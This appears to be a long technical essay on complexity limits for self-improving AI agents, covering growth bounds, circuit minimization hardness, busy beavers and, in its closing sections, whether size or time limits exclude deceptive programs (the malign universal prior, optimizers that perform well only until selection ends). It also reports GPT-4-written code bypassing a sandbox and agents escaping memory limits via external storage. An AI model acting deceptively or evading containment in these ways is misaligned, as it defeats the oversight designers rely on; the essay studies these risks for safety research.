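K(s) ≤ *l* + K(inputs) + K(t) + c,

where c is the length of the routine. Writing down t takes about log₂ t bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends.

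A sealed agent has no inputs, so only the step count t can add to its complexity. If its program has 10,000 bits and it runs for 2^60 steps, it gains at most 60 to 80 bits, depending on how we encode t to mark where it ends. An agent that reads a gigabyte a day can gain up to 8 billion bits a day. The table gives the largest possible gains at a billion steps a second, leaving out the constant c.

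| Running time | Sealed agent | Agent that reads a gigabyte a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | about 40 bits | about 93,000 bits |
| 1 day | about 57 bits | 8 billion bits |
| 36 years (2^60 steps) | about 72 bits | about 10^14 bits |

The second agent takes in more bits in about a tenth of a second than its initial program contains. Such input counts are upper limits on how much an agent's complexity can grow. A gigabyte of video of a blank wall, for example, adds almost nothing. Random numbers count as inputs, so an agent that stores coin tosses also grows in complexity, although it learns nothing useful.

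A part of the agent's memory can be more complex than the whole, because a description of the part also has to give its location. In an extreme example from Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), the history of a universe might be described in about 500 bits by stating its physical laws, while a single planet in it would take far more. An agent that has run for 2^60 steps has used at most about 2^60 memory cells, so giving the start and end of any stretch of them adds about 120 bits to the description.

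### The closed-system argument

Some researchers have concluded that a sealed program can't improve itself much. Matt Mahoney formalized the argument in 2008, and *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) summarizes it. Mahoney considers an endless series of programs in which each outputs the next when given a special input, and each does better than the last at a fixed goal. To reconstruct the n-th program, we need only the first program and n. After a million rewrites, the latest program is therefore at most about 30 bits more complex than the first. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that such a system could gain very little knowledge.

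Mahoney's notion of self-improvement excludes most of the ways agents improve. In *A model of RSI*, a 2008 mailing-list exchange, he limits it to improvement that uses no outside information that was unavailable at the start. He would count books on how to write books and the computer-aided design of faster computers as self-improvement, but not machine learning, education or evolution. The bound on complexity therefore doesn't apply to an agent that reads, experiments or trains on new data.

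Yampolskiy adds an argument that doesn't depend on complexity. Suppose a program can't solve some problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. The rewriting could count as part of the first program's solution, in which case the first program could solve the problem after all. Yampolskiy concludes that a program can't deliberately make itself more capable.

This works only if "can solve" ignores running time. If the first program would need a thousand years to solve a problem and its successor needs an hour, the rewrite is a large improvement. A comment on *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* similarly argues that a machine can build only machines it could already simulate, but the finished machine may run much faster than the simulation. Yudkowsky compares the claim that a builder must be as smart as what it builds to the claim that Einstein's mother must have been a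 great physicist.

Self-improvement can stop for other reasons. Yampolskiy describes a program that makes other programs faster. Applied to its own code, it might speed itself up by 20% the first time and 3% the second, and after a few more rounds it would find no further improvements.

### Conservation of information

The growth bound counts bits without regard to what they are about. Leonid Levin's law of conservation of information, which he stated in 1974, concerns how much an agent knows about some particular thing. Let I(x : y) be the number of bits that two strings x and y share, measured as Ruffini does for regulators and their worlds. Vereshchagin (2019), in *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974*, gives the law for a program A that processes x:

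I(A(x) : y) ≤ I(x : y) + c_A,

where c_A depends on A but not on x or y. Processing x with a short program can't add much information about y.

Suppose a sealed agent's program contains the first 56 bits of a safe's 256-bit key. The agent can calculate for centuries without getting any closer to the other 200 bits. Guessing hardly helps, because random processing adds d bits of information with a probability on the order of 2^−d, as *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* reports. The chance of gaining even 20 bits this way is roughly one in a million.

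If a device signals whether each key the agent tries is right, the agent is no longer sealed. Its inputs are a long series of "no" answers and then a "yes". The number of failed attempts identifies the missing part of the key and usually takes about 200 bits to write down. The agent gets this missing information from the device, but it may need up to 2^200 attempts.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove a version of the law for designers who use a program to generate a predictor. If the designers add r bits of new code to what they already have, the resulting predictor contains on average at most about r bits of additional information about the data. The same limit applies to an agent that writes its own successor.

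Running time can also carry information, which is why t appears in the growth bound. Among five-state Turing machines, which are very simple computers, the one that runs longest before halting takes 47,176,870 steps. Anyone who knows this number can find out which five-state machines halt by running each one for that many steps. A program can acquire such knowledge without any input if it waits long enough. But Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the waiting times grow faster than any computable function. One six-state machine is known to run for so many steps that the number of atoms in the universe, multiplied by the number of femtoseconds since the Big Bang, is negligible by comparison.

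In *Forbidden Information*, Levin postulates that no physical process, algorithmic or not, can create significant information about a specific mathematical sequence. He describes this as an extended form of the Church–Turing thesis and uses it to answer Gödel's suggestion that mathematicians might settle every clearly posed question by recognizing new axioms as true. Levin proves that any consistent way of answering all n-bit questions of a certain universal kind contains nearly n bits of information about a sequence that no program can print. If his postulate is true, nobody can find such a method for large n, however much they observe.

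### What a sealed program can still work out

More complexity doesn't necessarily make an agent more able. Yudkowsky remarks that swallowing a bucket of random bits would also make an agent more complex. An agent can gain ability while its complexity hardly changes. In his example, a 400-bit program simulates a vast universe in which civilizations evolve, do science and share what they learn. By the growth bound, everything they know adds almost nothing to the program's 400 bits, but they could still be far better at mathematics than the person who wrote the program.

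Some tasks do require complexity. By Legg's lower bound, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n bits must itself have a complexity of nearly n bits. A sealed 10,000-bit agent therefore can't become such a predictor for n = 11,000. But these limits are far above what real programs achieve. A similar theorem does not rule out a 500-state Turing machine that solves the halting problem for machines of up to about 500 states, but Yudkowsky would be astonished if any 500-state machine solved it for all machines of up to 50 states.

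An agent needs time to work out the consequences of a short program, and logical depth and Sunehag's measures make this precise. Finzi and colleagues point out that, in practice, having a program is different from having its results. Someone with unlimited time could rebuild AlphaZero's trained network from the rules of the game and the learning algorithm, but anyone else has to store the network, which takes megabytes, or repeat thousands of hours of computation on specialized chips.

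Computation doesn't always produce something worth learning. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells looks like after 48 steps of a fixed rule, which sets each cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbors. They compared three equally short rules. The models soon mastered rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern. They made no progress on rule 30, whose results look random. They kept improving on rule 54 as they trained, and learned far more structure from it than from either of the others. Finzi and colleagues therefore recommend generating artificial training data with processes that are hard to run backwards.

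Agents that train on problems they invent face the same difficulty. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), one language model proposes tasks and another learns to solve them. In preliminary experiments, stronger proposers generated data with more for the solver to learn. But improving only the proposer could reduce how much there was to learn, presumably because the solver couldn't keep up. Both models had to improve together for that amount to keep rising.

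### The genome as an initial program

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Turing guessed that a child's brain contains "Rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." The human genome gives an upper limit on the size of the inherited mechanism. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each takes 2 bits because there are four kinds. The total is about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes, and the genome's shortest description is smaller because the genome contains many repetitions.

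A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and on the order of 100 trillion connections. It takes 37 bits to pick out one neuron, so a list of where each connection leads would take about 460 terabytes, or 600,000 times the size of the genome. The genome can't contain such a list, so it must contain rules for growing a brain. Experience adds information, but at a gigabyte a day, twenty years would add 7.3 terabytes, less than 2% of the list. At that rate, most of the detail in the wiring would have to follow from the rules or come from chance events during growth.

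The genome's length also understates what a newborn starts with, because DNA does nothing without a cell to read it. The cell corresponds to the reference machine, and the 775-megabyte figure does not include it.

Shuvaev and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, applied this idea to artificial neural networks. They replaced the full list of connection strengths with a much smaller network that takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. This shortened the description of several standard networks by orders of magnitude. Before any training of their own, the rebuilt networks sometimes performed almost as well as fully trained ones. On complex problems, they also adapted better to new tasks. The method loses detail and wouldn't work for an arbitrary list of connections, so it relies on the patterns in networks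 that do something useful.

### How much a language model can hold

A language model also starts from a short program, made up of a network design and a training procedure, and gets most of its information from data. Its number of parameters limits how much of this information it can keep. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures this limit by training models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn. It calculates how much a model has memorized by counting how many fewer bits it takes to encode the strings with the trained model than without it.

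This amount rose as the researchers added strings, then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters, each stored in 16 bits, held about 25 million bits, less than a quarter of its file size. Storing each parameter in 32 bits doubled the file size but raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. A model's file can therefore be much larger than the amount of information it has learned.

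When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorized particular passages until they were full. With more text than that, they memorized less and relied more on general patterns. One model with 8 billion parameters was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorize 3.6 gigabytes, about a two-thousandth of that text. To memorize a gigabyte of patternless data every day, a model would need 2.2 billion new parameters daily.

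### Why skills shrink and facts do not

The number of parameters needed for a given score on standard tests has been falling. According to the "densing law", proposed in 2025, capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. That is a tenfold gain in about three years, whereas doubling every 3.5 months would give more than a thousandfold. Either much smaller models can now match the old one too, or progress on these tests has been slower than the law implies.

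Li argues that the law applies to skills such as reasoning and following instructions, because a better design can carry out the same procedure with fewer parameters. Storing a fact, however, takes a minimum number of bits under any design. For example, if a model contains only the information that a university was founded in the last 500 years, storing the exact year takes about 9 more bits.

To test the idea, Li wrote 1,400 questions about facts of increasing obscurity, leaving out any whose answers a model could derive. If the densing law applied to facts, scores among models of the same size should have risen by 1.29 percentage points with each month of later release. Across 100 open models with known release dates, they rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

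For models that activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number active, as one would expect if facts take up storage whether or not the model is using them. Li's results don't show how much of a model's usefulness depends on such facts, because the questions test only those facts.

A model can also look up a fact instead of storing it. Li cites a 2023 study by Mallen and colleagues in which retrieving documents helped with obscure facts that models couldn't reliably recall. The instructions for using a search engine may take a few thousand bits, while the documents it finds can total any number of terabytes.

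Tools can make an agent more capable even if its parameters never change. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program that improves other programs by asking GPT-4 for suggestions and keeping the best one, then ran it on its own code. The resulting program was better at improving programs for several other tasks, and some versions used search methods that GPT-4 had suggested. Most of the system's knowledge was in GPT-4, which stayed the same throughout, so a size limit on the short program alone would have left out almost everything the system relied on.

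### Can a limit keep hold of a growing agent?

The most direct fix is to limit the agent's memory at every step, as Orseau and Ring do before they move the agent into its environment. The complexity of the agent's state then never exceeds *l* by more than a constant, whatever the agent reads. But a limit tight enough for a short initial program leaves little room to learn. An agent with 10,000 bits of memory, for example, can store about 1,250 characters of text.

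An agent can get around this limit by keeping notes elsewhere. A Turing machine with a handful of states can carry out any computation if it has enough tape to write on. Yampolskiy observes that any external memory a system can write to becomes part of the system. The limit would therefore have to cover every file, website and sheet of paper that the agent can write to and read, as well as any other agents that can remember things for it.

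An agent can come to behave very differently from its initial program, even under a strict memory limit. A program of a few hundred bits can read another program from its inputs and run it. If the agent has 10,000 bits of memory, whoever supplies the inputs can replace nearly all of its behavior without exceeding the limit.

Sealing the agent off prevents this and makes the growth bound useful. Designers can also allow a fixed amount of input. If they answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the agent gains at most about 1,000 bits, plus the bits for t. They would also have to control when the answers arrive, since an answer that can arrive at any of 1,024 moments carries 10 more bits.

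A sealed agent can't learn about current events or anything else its designers leave out. It can still become very good at chess, mathematics or any other subject whose rules fit in its initial program. Yampolskiy leaves open whether a self-improving system could run in isolation at all, and suggests that access to outside information might be a way to control its speed. Isolation can also fail in practice. Zelikman and colleagues found that code written by GPT-4 sometimes bypassed the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it.

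Designers could instead forbid the agent to create a successor larger than itself. This rule requires a clear boundary between a program and its data. Denis, another member of the mailing list, argued in the exchange with Mahoney that there is no real difference between the two, and Mahoney agreed. An agent that may not lengthen its program can still store new instructions as data and have the old program carry them out. If the rule also covers data, it becomes a limit on total memory.

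A size limit also becomes less restrictive as designs improve. A limit of 10 billion parameters would have excluded the 70-billion-parameter model of 2023 in Li's example, but it allows the 7-billion-parameter model that matched it in 2026. The limit would still restrict how many unrelated facts the parameters can hold, because 10 billion parameters at 3.6 bits each store at most 4.5 gigabytes.

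## The difficulty of finding and checking short programs

A size limit helps designers only if they can find a good program that fits within it and work out what that program does. Both tasks can be extremely hard even when the program is very short.

### Proving that no shorter program exists

No program can compute K(x) for every x, because another program could use it to print a string whose complexity exceeds that second program's own length. There is also a limit on proving that no short program prints a particular string. Chaitin showed in the 1970s that for any formal system that proves only true statements, there is a number B such that the system can't prove "K(x) > B" for any string x.

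The same argument underlies Legg's theorem about predictors that no proof can certify. Suppose a program of about 1,000 bits can search through all the system's proofs. If one of them showed that some string has a complexity above 2,000 bits, the program could find that proof and print the string, which is impossible because the program is shorter than 2,000 bits. Yet nearly all strings of 3,000 bits have a complexity above 2,000, because there are far too few programs of 2,000 bits or fewer to print them.

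The argument also applies to policies. Suppose a designer has a million-bit agent and suspects that no 2,000-bit program could carry out the same policy. The designer may well be right, but can't prove it in this system.

### Searching under a time limit

A time limit makes the shortest program computable, because we can run every candidate, as AIXItl does. The question is whether a faster method exists.

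The answer depends on whether two classes of problems, P and NP, are equal. P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, as it can check a proposed short program by running it. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time method. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, December 3, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that the question was still open and that he did not expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine".

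Much of the research concerns circuits, which are easier to analyze than programs. A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of input bits, n. The minimum circuit size problem is to decide, given the full table of a function's 2^n outputs and a number s, whether some circuit of at most s gates computes the function.

For n = 20, the truth table has 1,048,576 entries. The function that reports whether the number of 1s is odd needs only 57 gates, not counting NOT gates, but there are well over 10^100 ways to connect 57 gates. Almost all functions of 20 bits need far larger circuits, on the order of 2^20/20, or about 52,000 gates. Claude Shannon proved this in 1949 by counting circuits, but his proof doesn't identify any such function. Carmosino, Dang and Jackman report in *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* that the best known lower bound for any specific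 function in NP is only about 5n gates.

### Which versions are NP-hard

| Task: find the smallest circuit that matches… | NP-hard? |
|---|---|
| a full table, using only an OR of ANDs | yes, since the 1970s |
| a full table with several output bits | yes, since 2020 |
| a table with missing entries | yes, since 2022 |
| a full table with one output bit | open |

*NP-Hardness of Circuit Minimization for Multi-Output Functions* (Ilango, Loff and Oliveira, 2020) proved the result in the second row, and Shuichi Hirahara proved the one in the third. Both proofs use random numbers to translate other NP-hard problems into circuit problems, so the circuit problems have no fast method unless every problem in NP has a fast randomized one.

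The table with missing entries is closest to an agent's position, because the agent has seen the right answers in only some situations and wants the smallest rule that fits them. Ilango and colleagues show that anyone who can compute the size of the smallest circuit that fits such a table can also find the circuit with little extra work, and that learning circuits from random examples is equivalent to an average-case version of this problem.

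Hirahara's 2022 work also shows that it is NP-hard to find the shortest program that fits a given set of examples with answers and runs within a time limit, or even a program somewhat longer than the shortest. Ker-I Ko had raised this question in 1990 and shown that a large family of standard proof techniques could not settle it. Hirahara's proof encrypts information with random functions and shows that a small program can't encode many of these functions.

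An agent therefore can't rely on any fast method to find the shortest hypothesis in every case. But the Occam bound only requires a hypothesis that is short enough, and the agent's data may be much easier than the worst case. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that good tools now solve many practical instances of NP-hard problems.

The difficulty of the problem in the last row of the table has been an open question for about fifty years. Murray and Williams (2017), in *On the (Non) NP-Hardness of Computing Circuit Complexity*, note that a fast method for solving it would rule out pseudorandom functions, which cryptographers use to imitate random ones. However, a standard proof that the problem is NP-hard would also settle another major open question, so it is probably out of reach of current techniques. Ilango, in *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit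 Size Problem with a Random Oracle*, proves NP-hardness in a setting where all computations can consult the same random function, and considers this the strongest evidence yet that the ordinary problem is NP-hard.

### The link to cryptography

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes is probably an example. Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved in 2020 that one-way functions exist if and only if time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is "mildly" hard to compute on average. "Mildly" hard means that every fast algorithm gets the exact value wrong for at least a fraction 1/p(n) of all n-bit strings, where p is some fixed polynomial.

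One direction of the proof uses a function that takes a program, runs it for *t* steps, and outputs the program's length and whatever it printed. Reversing this function means finding a program of a given length that prints a given string. Anyone who could do that could find a string's time-bounded complexity by trying lengths of 1, 2, 3 and so on until one succeeded. So if the complexity is hard to compute, the function is hard to reverse.

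For the other direction, cryptographers can use any one-way function to stretch a short random key into a longer string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. The stretched string has a short, fast program, while a string of coin tosses almost never does. A fast way to compute time-bounded complexity would therefore tell them apart.

If secure encryption is possible, an agent can thus meet data that follow a short, fast rule it has no realistic chance of finding. Liu and Pass's theorem doesn't establish how often this happens. It concerns exact complexity values, and for most n-bit strings the guess "about n bits" is nearly right. Allender and Hirahara, in *New Insights on the (Non)-Hardness of Circuit Minimization and Related Problems*, show that if one-way functions exist, no fast method can approximate the complexity of every n-bit string, even within a factor of nearly n.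 They also prove that this approximation problem is not NP-complete, so it lies strictly between P and the hardest problems in NP.

### What AI settled in 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for n yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. It stated that every algorithm for this problem needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm takes about 2^(n log log n/√(log n)) steps, ignoring a constant factor in the exponent.

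The algorithm reduces the exponent only slightly at realistic sizes. If the constant is 1, the exponent for a million variables drops from 1,000,000 to about 967,000, and older algorithms for 3-SAT already achieve a smaller exponent. The algorithm also doesn't carry over to all of NP, because translating other problems into 3-SAT often adds too many variables.

The refutation removed the basis for some results about finding small circuits. Before Hirahara's proof, the main evidence that finding them is hard for tables with missing entries was that a fast method would refute the exponential-time hypothesis. Hirahara's proof doesn't depend on that hypothesis, but *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026) relied on it three months before it was refuted. Carmosino and colleagues had proposed using the hypothesis to show that the problem with full tables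 is hard, but such a result would now be much less informative.

As far as published lists show, AI has not settled the minimum circuit size problem itself. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of OpenAI results in theoretical computer science as of October 7, and none of their titles is about circuit minimization or Kolmogorov complexity. On December 3, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported two proofs of the "VP versus VNP" conjecture, a counterpart of P versus NP for circuits that add and multiply. The conjecture implies that some specific polynomials need very large circuits of this kind, but it doesn't give a similar bound for Boolean circuits.

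### Rice's theorem

Once designers have a short program, they still need to know what it does. Some properties depend only on what a program outputs for each input, and hold for some programs but not others. Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has a given property of this kind.

No program can determine, for every agent, whether it will ever open a certain valve. If one could, we could use it to determine whether any program q halts. We would write an agent that runs q, without letting it control the valve, and opens the valve only if q finishes. Checking whether this agent ever opens the valve would then show whether q halts, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine for every q.

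A size limit leaves only finitely many programs, so a table of correct verdicts for them exists, and a checker could contain it. Rice's theorem doesn't forbid such a checker, but someone would have to work out every verdict in the table to build it.

### The busy beaver problem

The busy beaver problem is an attempt to fill in such a table for the smallest programs. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, which here starts with a 0 in every cell. For each state and each symbol it might read, an instruction gives the symbol to write, the direction to move, and the next state or "halt". A machine with five states and two symbols has ten instructions, each with 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 possibilities. There are 24^10 (about 63 trillion) such machines, so specifying one takes at most 46 bits, which is less than six characters of text.

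BB(5), the longest run of any five-state machine that halts, is 47,176,870 steps. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine that runs this long, and a modern computer can run it in under a second. Proving that this is the maximum required showing that every five-state machine still running after that many steps would run forever.

*Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Xu, 2024) describes how an online team narrowed the problem to about 30 undecided machines, and proves that one of the two hardest never halts. The team completed the proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value in 2024, 35 years after the record machine was discovered, and the proof assistant Coq checked it. The credits in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (bbchallenge Collaboration, 2025) list several general methods for recognizing machines that run forever, along with separate proofs for "sporadic"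 machines.

There are 28^12 six-state machines, so describing one takes about 58 bits. BB(6) is still unknown. The table shows how its best lower bound has grown, based on BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* and Aaronson's *Busy Beaver Updates*.

| Year | BB(6) is at least |
|---|---|
| 1964 | 436 |
| 1982 | 4,208,824 |
| 1990 | 8,690,333,381,690,951 |
| 2010 | about 10^36,534 |
| 2022 | a tower of fifteen 10s (10 to the power 10 to the power 10…) |
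| 2025 | 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 |

Here 10↑↑8 means a tower of eight 10s. The 2025 bound is a tower of 10s whose height is another tower of 10s, whose height is 10↑↑8. Nobody can find out what such a machine does by running it.

Researchers considerably reduced the number of undecided six-state machines in February 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026). Antihydra, one of the machines still undecided, in effect starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down. It halts if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers come up about equally often, as they seem to, it never halts. But proving that it never halts would mean solving a problem much like the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd.

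### A machine that set theory can't settle

Some machines run forever even though the usual axioms of mathematics can't prove that they do. Consider a machine that goes through all proofs in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics, and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If the theory is consistent, the machine runs forever. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so set theory can't prove that the machine runs forever.

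BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the smallest known machines of this kind. The record was 7,910 states in May 2016 and 432 in August 2025. In October 2026 it fell from 432 to 215 in ten days, with the help of ChatGPT and Claude. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the 215-state machine, which has a computer-checked proof. (theHigherGeometer (2026) reports a 192-state machine from November, but it concerns a different theory, New Foundations.)

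| States | Bits to specify a machine | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46 | all machines settled in 2024 |
| 6 | 58 | open |
| 20 | 256 | set theory fails by this size, if Scott Aaronson's conjecture is right |
| 215 | about 4,200 | set theory can't settle at least one machine |

Aaronson made that conjecture in 2020. After the 2025 bound on BB(6), he wrote in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he should probably lower his estimate.

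An agent could simulate one step of the 215-state machine before each action and open the valve if the machine halts. Its program would need about 4,200 bits plus a short simulator. If set theory is consistent, the agent will never open the valve, but set theory can't prove that it never will. Designers who assume that set theory is consistent can prove it easily. This agent is also artificial, and many programs of the same length are easy to understand.

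### What makes checking possible, and what it costs

Designers can avoid these problems by considering only programs they can check. One way is to limit running time. As with the safe, the limit has to cover the whole run rather than each action, because the agent with the valve does very little work per action. If the whole run is short, designers can watch what the program does on a given input.

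They would have to repeat this for every possible input. An agent that receives 30 binary observations has 2^30 possible input sequences, and testing them all takes about 12 days at a millisecond each. With 60 observations, it takes 36 million years. Deciding whether any input makes a time-limited program open the valve is NP-hard. Practical solvers can often decide this without trying every input, but they are not guaranteed to finish in time. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new 3-SAT algorithm will ever beat these solvers.

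Another option is a restricted programming language. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes one that Alan Cobham designed, which builds functions from a few simple operations and a limited form of recursion. Every program in the language finishes in polynomial time, and the language can express every function computable in polynomial time. But a program in the language can still simulate q for as many steps as there are bits in its input, and open the valve if q has halted by then. Designers would again have to solve the halting problem to know whether any input opens the valve.

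Stricter languages can rule this out by giving programs a fixed amount of memory. A checker can then examine every state the program can reach, but 100 bits of memory allow 2^100 states. Restricted languages can also make programs much longer. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for any computable factor, however large, there are functions whose shortest program in a language where every program halts is longer than their shortest ordinary program by that factor. An agent that fits a size limit in an ordinary language may therefore be far too long in a safer one.

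Designers can also demand a proof for each program. Fortnow notes that even a claim about running time that is "painfully obviously true" to a person can be very complicated to prove in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. AI is making such work easier. While Fortnow was preparing the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a much harder result about computation with little memory.

Reducing the computation that proofs require would not help with programs that have no proof, or only one too long to find. Designers who insist on proofs have to reject these programs, as AIXItl does, however well the programs perform.

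## Whether limits on size or time exclude deceptive programs

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that a preference for short programs may favor deceptive ones, so a tight size limit may not exclude them. Designers who can't check what a short program will do might hope otherwise, because a deceptive program seems to need more than an honest one does: an aim of its own, a plan for achieving it, and a way to tell when selection is over. Limits on running time look more promising, but they leave gaps too.

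### An agent inside the shortest predictor

Christiano's argument concerns anyone who makes predictions with the universal prior. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) introduces it with an imaginary programming language that works like Python but ignores every character outside quotation marks unless it appears ten times in a row. Python has a command that runs quoted text as code, so the shortest way to write almost any long program in the new language is to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and run it with that command. If the new language has safety features that Python lacks, its shortest programs bypass them.

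The detour that worries Christiano goes through another universe:

1. The universal prior penalizes a program's length but not its running time, so a program that simulates a whole universe can have a large weight if that universe has simple laws.
2. In some simple universes, intelligent beings with aims of their own evolve.
3. Some of these beings work out that their universe is simple, and that programs which simulate it therefore carry weight in the universal prior. Whatever such a program outputs influences people elsewhere who rely on the prior.
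4. The beings find a place that a short program might read its output from, such as one particular cell, and write accurate predictions of another universe there. Each correct prediction adds to their program's standing. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, they write whatever serves their aims.
5. No honest program that predicts equally well is much shorter.

Xu estimates the lengths with the Game of Life. Its rules take as little as 6 bytes in one programming language, a starting pattern on an 8 × 8 grid takes 8 bytes, and an instruction such as "read this cell every so many steps" takes perhaps 2. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits. It is a guess that any pattern that small leads to intelligent life, and Xu gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. A size limit that excluded such programs would also exclude nearly everything useful.

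The fifth step depends on how much an honest program has to specify. To predict what a camera on Earth will record, the program must specify the laws of physics and the camera's location in the universe, which may take many bits. The beings can save some of these bits because they care only about places where someone uses the prior to make an important decision. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a reference machine that suits them, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring all other cases, the beings can give the ones they care about 10^9 to 10^12 times as much weight, which is equivalent to saving 30 to 40 bits of program length.

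A deceptive program would be longer than an honest one if it needed an added instruction to deceive. A 30-bit instruction to change behavior next January, for example, would make a policy start about a billion times less likely. Xu argues that the simulated universe contains no such instruction, because the beings decide for themselves when to stop predicting honestly, and their decision follows from the same laws and starting pattern as everything else they do.

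### Could the beings succeed?

*Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (nostalgebraist, 2024) points out that beings inside a program can't simulate anyone who uses the universal prior, because the prior is incomputable. They can study only computable substitutes. People who want answers in a reasonable time would choose a substitute that favors fast programs, and a program that simulates countless irrelevant galaxies is very slow. The beings would also have to simulate a world that runs their own program. That simulation would lag so far behind that it would reach the moment when someone reads their output only after that moment had passed.

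One reply to nostalgebraist is that the beings don't need an exact simulation. An adviser trying to sway a government can use rough knowledge of how it chooses whom to trust, without building a copy of it. This reply weakens the objection, but nobody has shown that rough knowledge would be enough for the beings.

Another objection, from an exchange under *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, is that the beings can't observe how the machine that runs them produces its output. If the machine has 80 output instructions, and each may write 0, write 1 or do nothing, there are 3^80, or about 10^38, possibilities. Nothing in the beings' world shows which is right, so they can only guess, however intelligent they are. Christiano answers that they can ignore the possibilities they have no control over and act on many of the others at once. An honest program faces the same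 difficulty, because very few output rules read the data from one particular camera. He thinks a rule is more likely to pick out something conspicuous, such as the highest-energy events in the universe, which an advanced civilization could control.

This reply seems right that the relative length of the two kinds of program is what matters. But nobody has calculated either length, so the comparison remains a matter of judgment.

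In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) describes taking the argument more seriously than before. The universal prior treats the predictor as something outside the world, so it doesn't account for the predictor running on a computer. A hypothesis in which someone deliberately simulates the predictor can explain that fact in few bits. Wyeth still lists many conditions for the argument to work: the simulators' universe must be simple, produce life fairly early and have a great deal of computing power, and its inhabitants must care about influencing universes they will never visit. They may also have to coordinate with rivals who have different aims. Xu suggests that a hundred rival civilizations could each act with a probability of 1%. Whenever an important moment passes without interference, hypotheses that predicted interference lose weight. Wyeth guesses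 that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

A commenter on Wyeth's essay proposes a version that computers could run, which limits both the length and the running time of the programs. Its total prediction error is at most that of any efficient program within the limits, plus about that program's length in bits. Another commenter objects that such a bound can't rule out deceptive programs, because they may predict perfectly for years and make errors only when it matters. The objection is correct, since a bound that allows 1,000 wrong predictions also allows a single one at the decisive moment.

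### Why a time limit might help

*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) gives a simpler version of the argument about length that doesn't need other universes. Many short programs are powerful optimizers with simple aims, and the shortest program that performs some complex task may well be one of them. Most simple aims conflict with what the designers want. But being chosen by the designers can help an optimizer achieve almost any aim, so it performs the task well until it has a better option. Hubinger adds that this reasoning doesn't carry over directly to real machine learning.

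A deceptive program has to work out that it should perform well and keep checking whether selection is over. An honest program skips both steps, so designers who select strongly for speed should end up with the honest one.

Time penalties also count heavily against programs that simulate universes. Under the speed prior S_Kt, a program that takes 2^200 times as many steps as an honest one receives a penalty 200 bits larger, far more than the 30 to 40 bits in Xu's estimate. But if the honest program also simulates a universe from its beginning, both receive about the same time penalty.

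A review published with Xu's essay argues that speed priors don't remove the danger. A predictor can come to believe that it is inside a simulation, and guess what the simulators want, without itself simulating a universe. It needs only a preference for simple explanations, enough reasoning power, and hypotheses about its own observations rather than about the world as a whole.

### The smallest circuit for a task

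Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, posed a simpler version of the problem. He considered the circuit with the fewest gates that performs some task, such as predicting a person's behavior to a given accuracy, and asked whether it could be a goal-directed agent that performs the task only as a means to something else.

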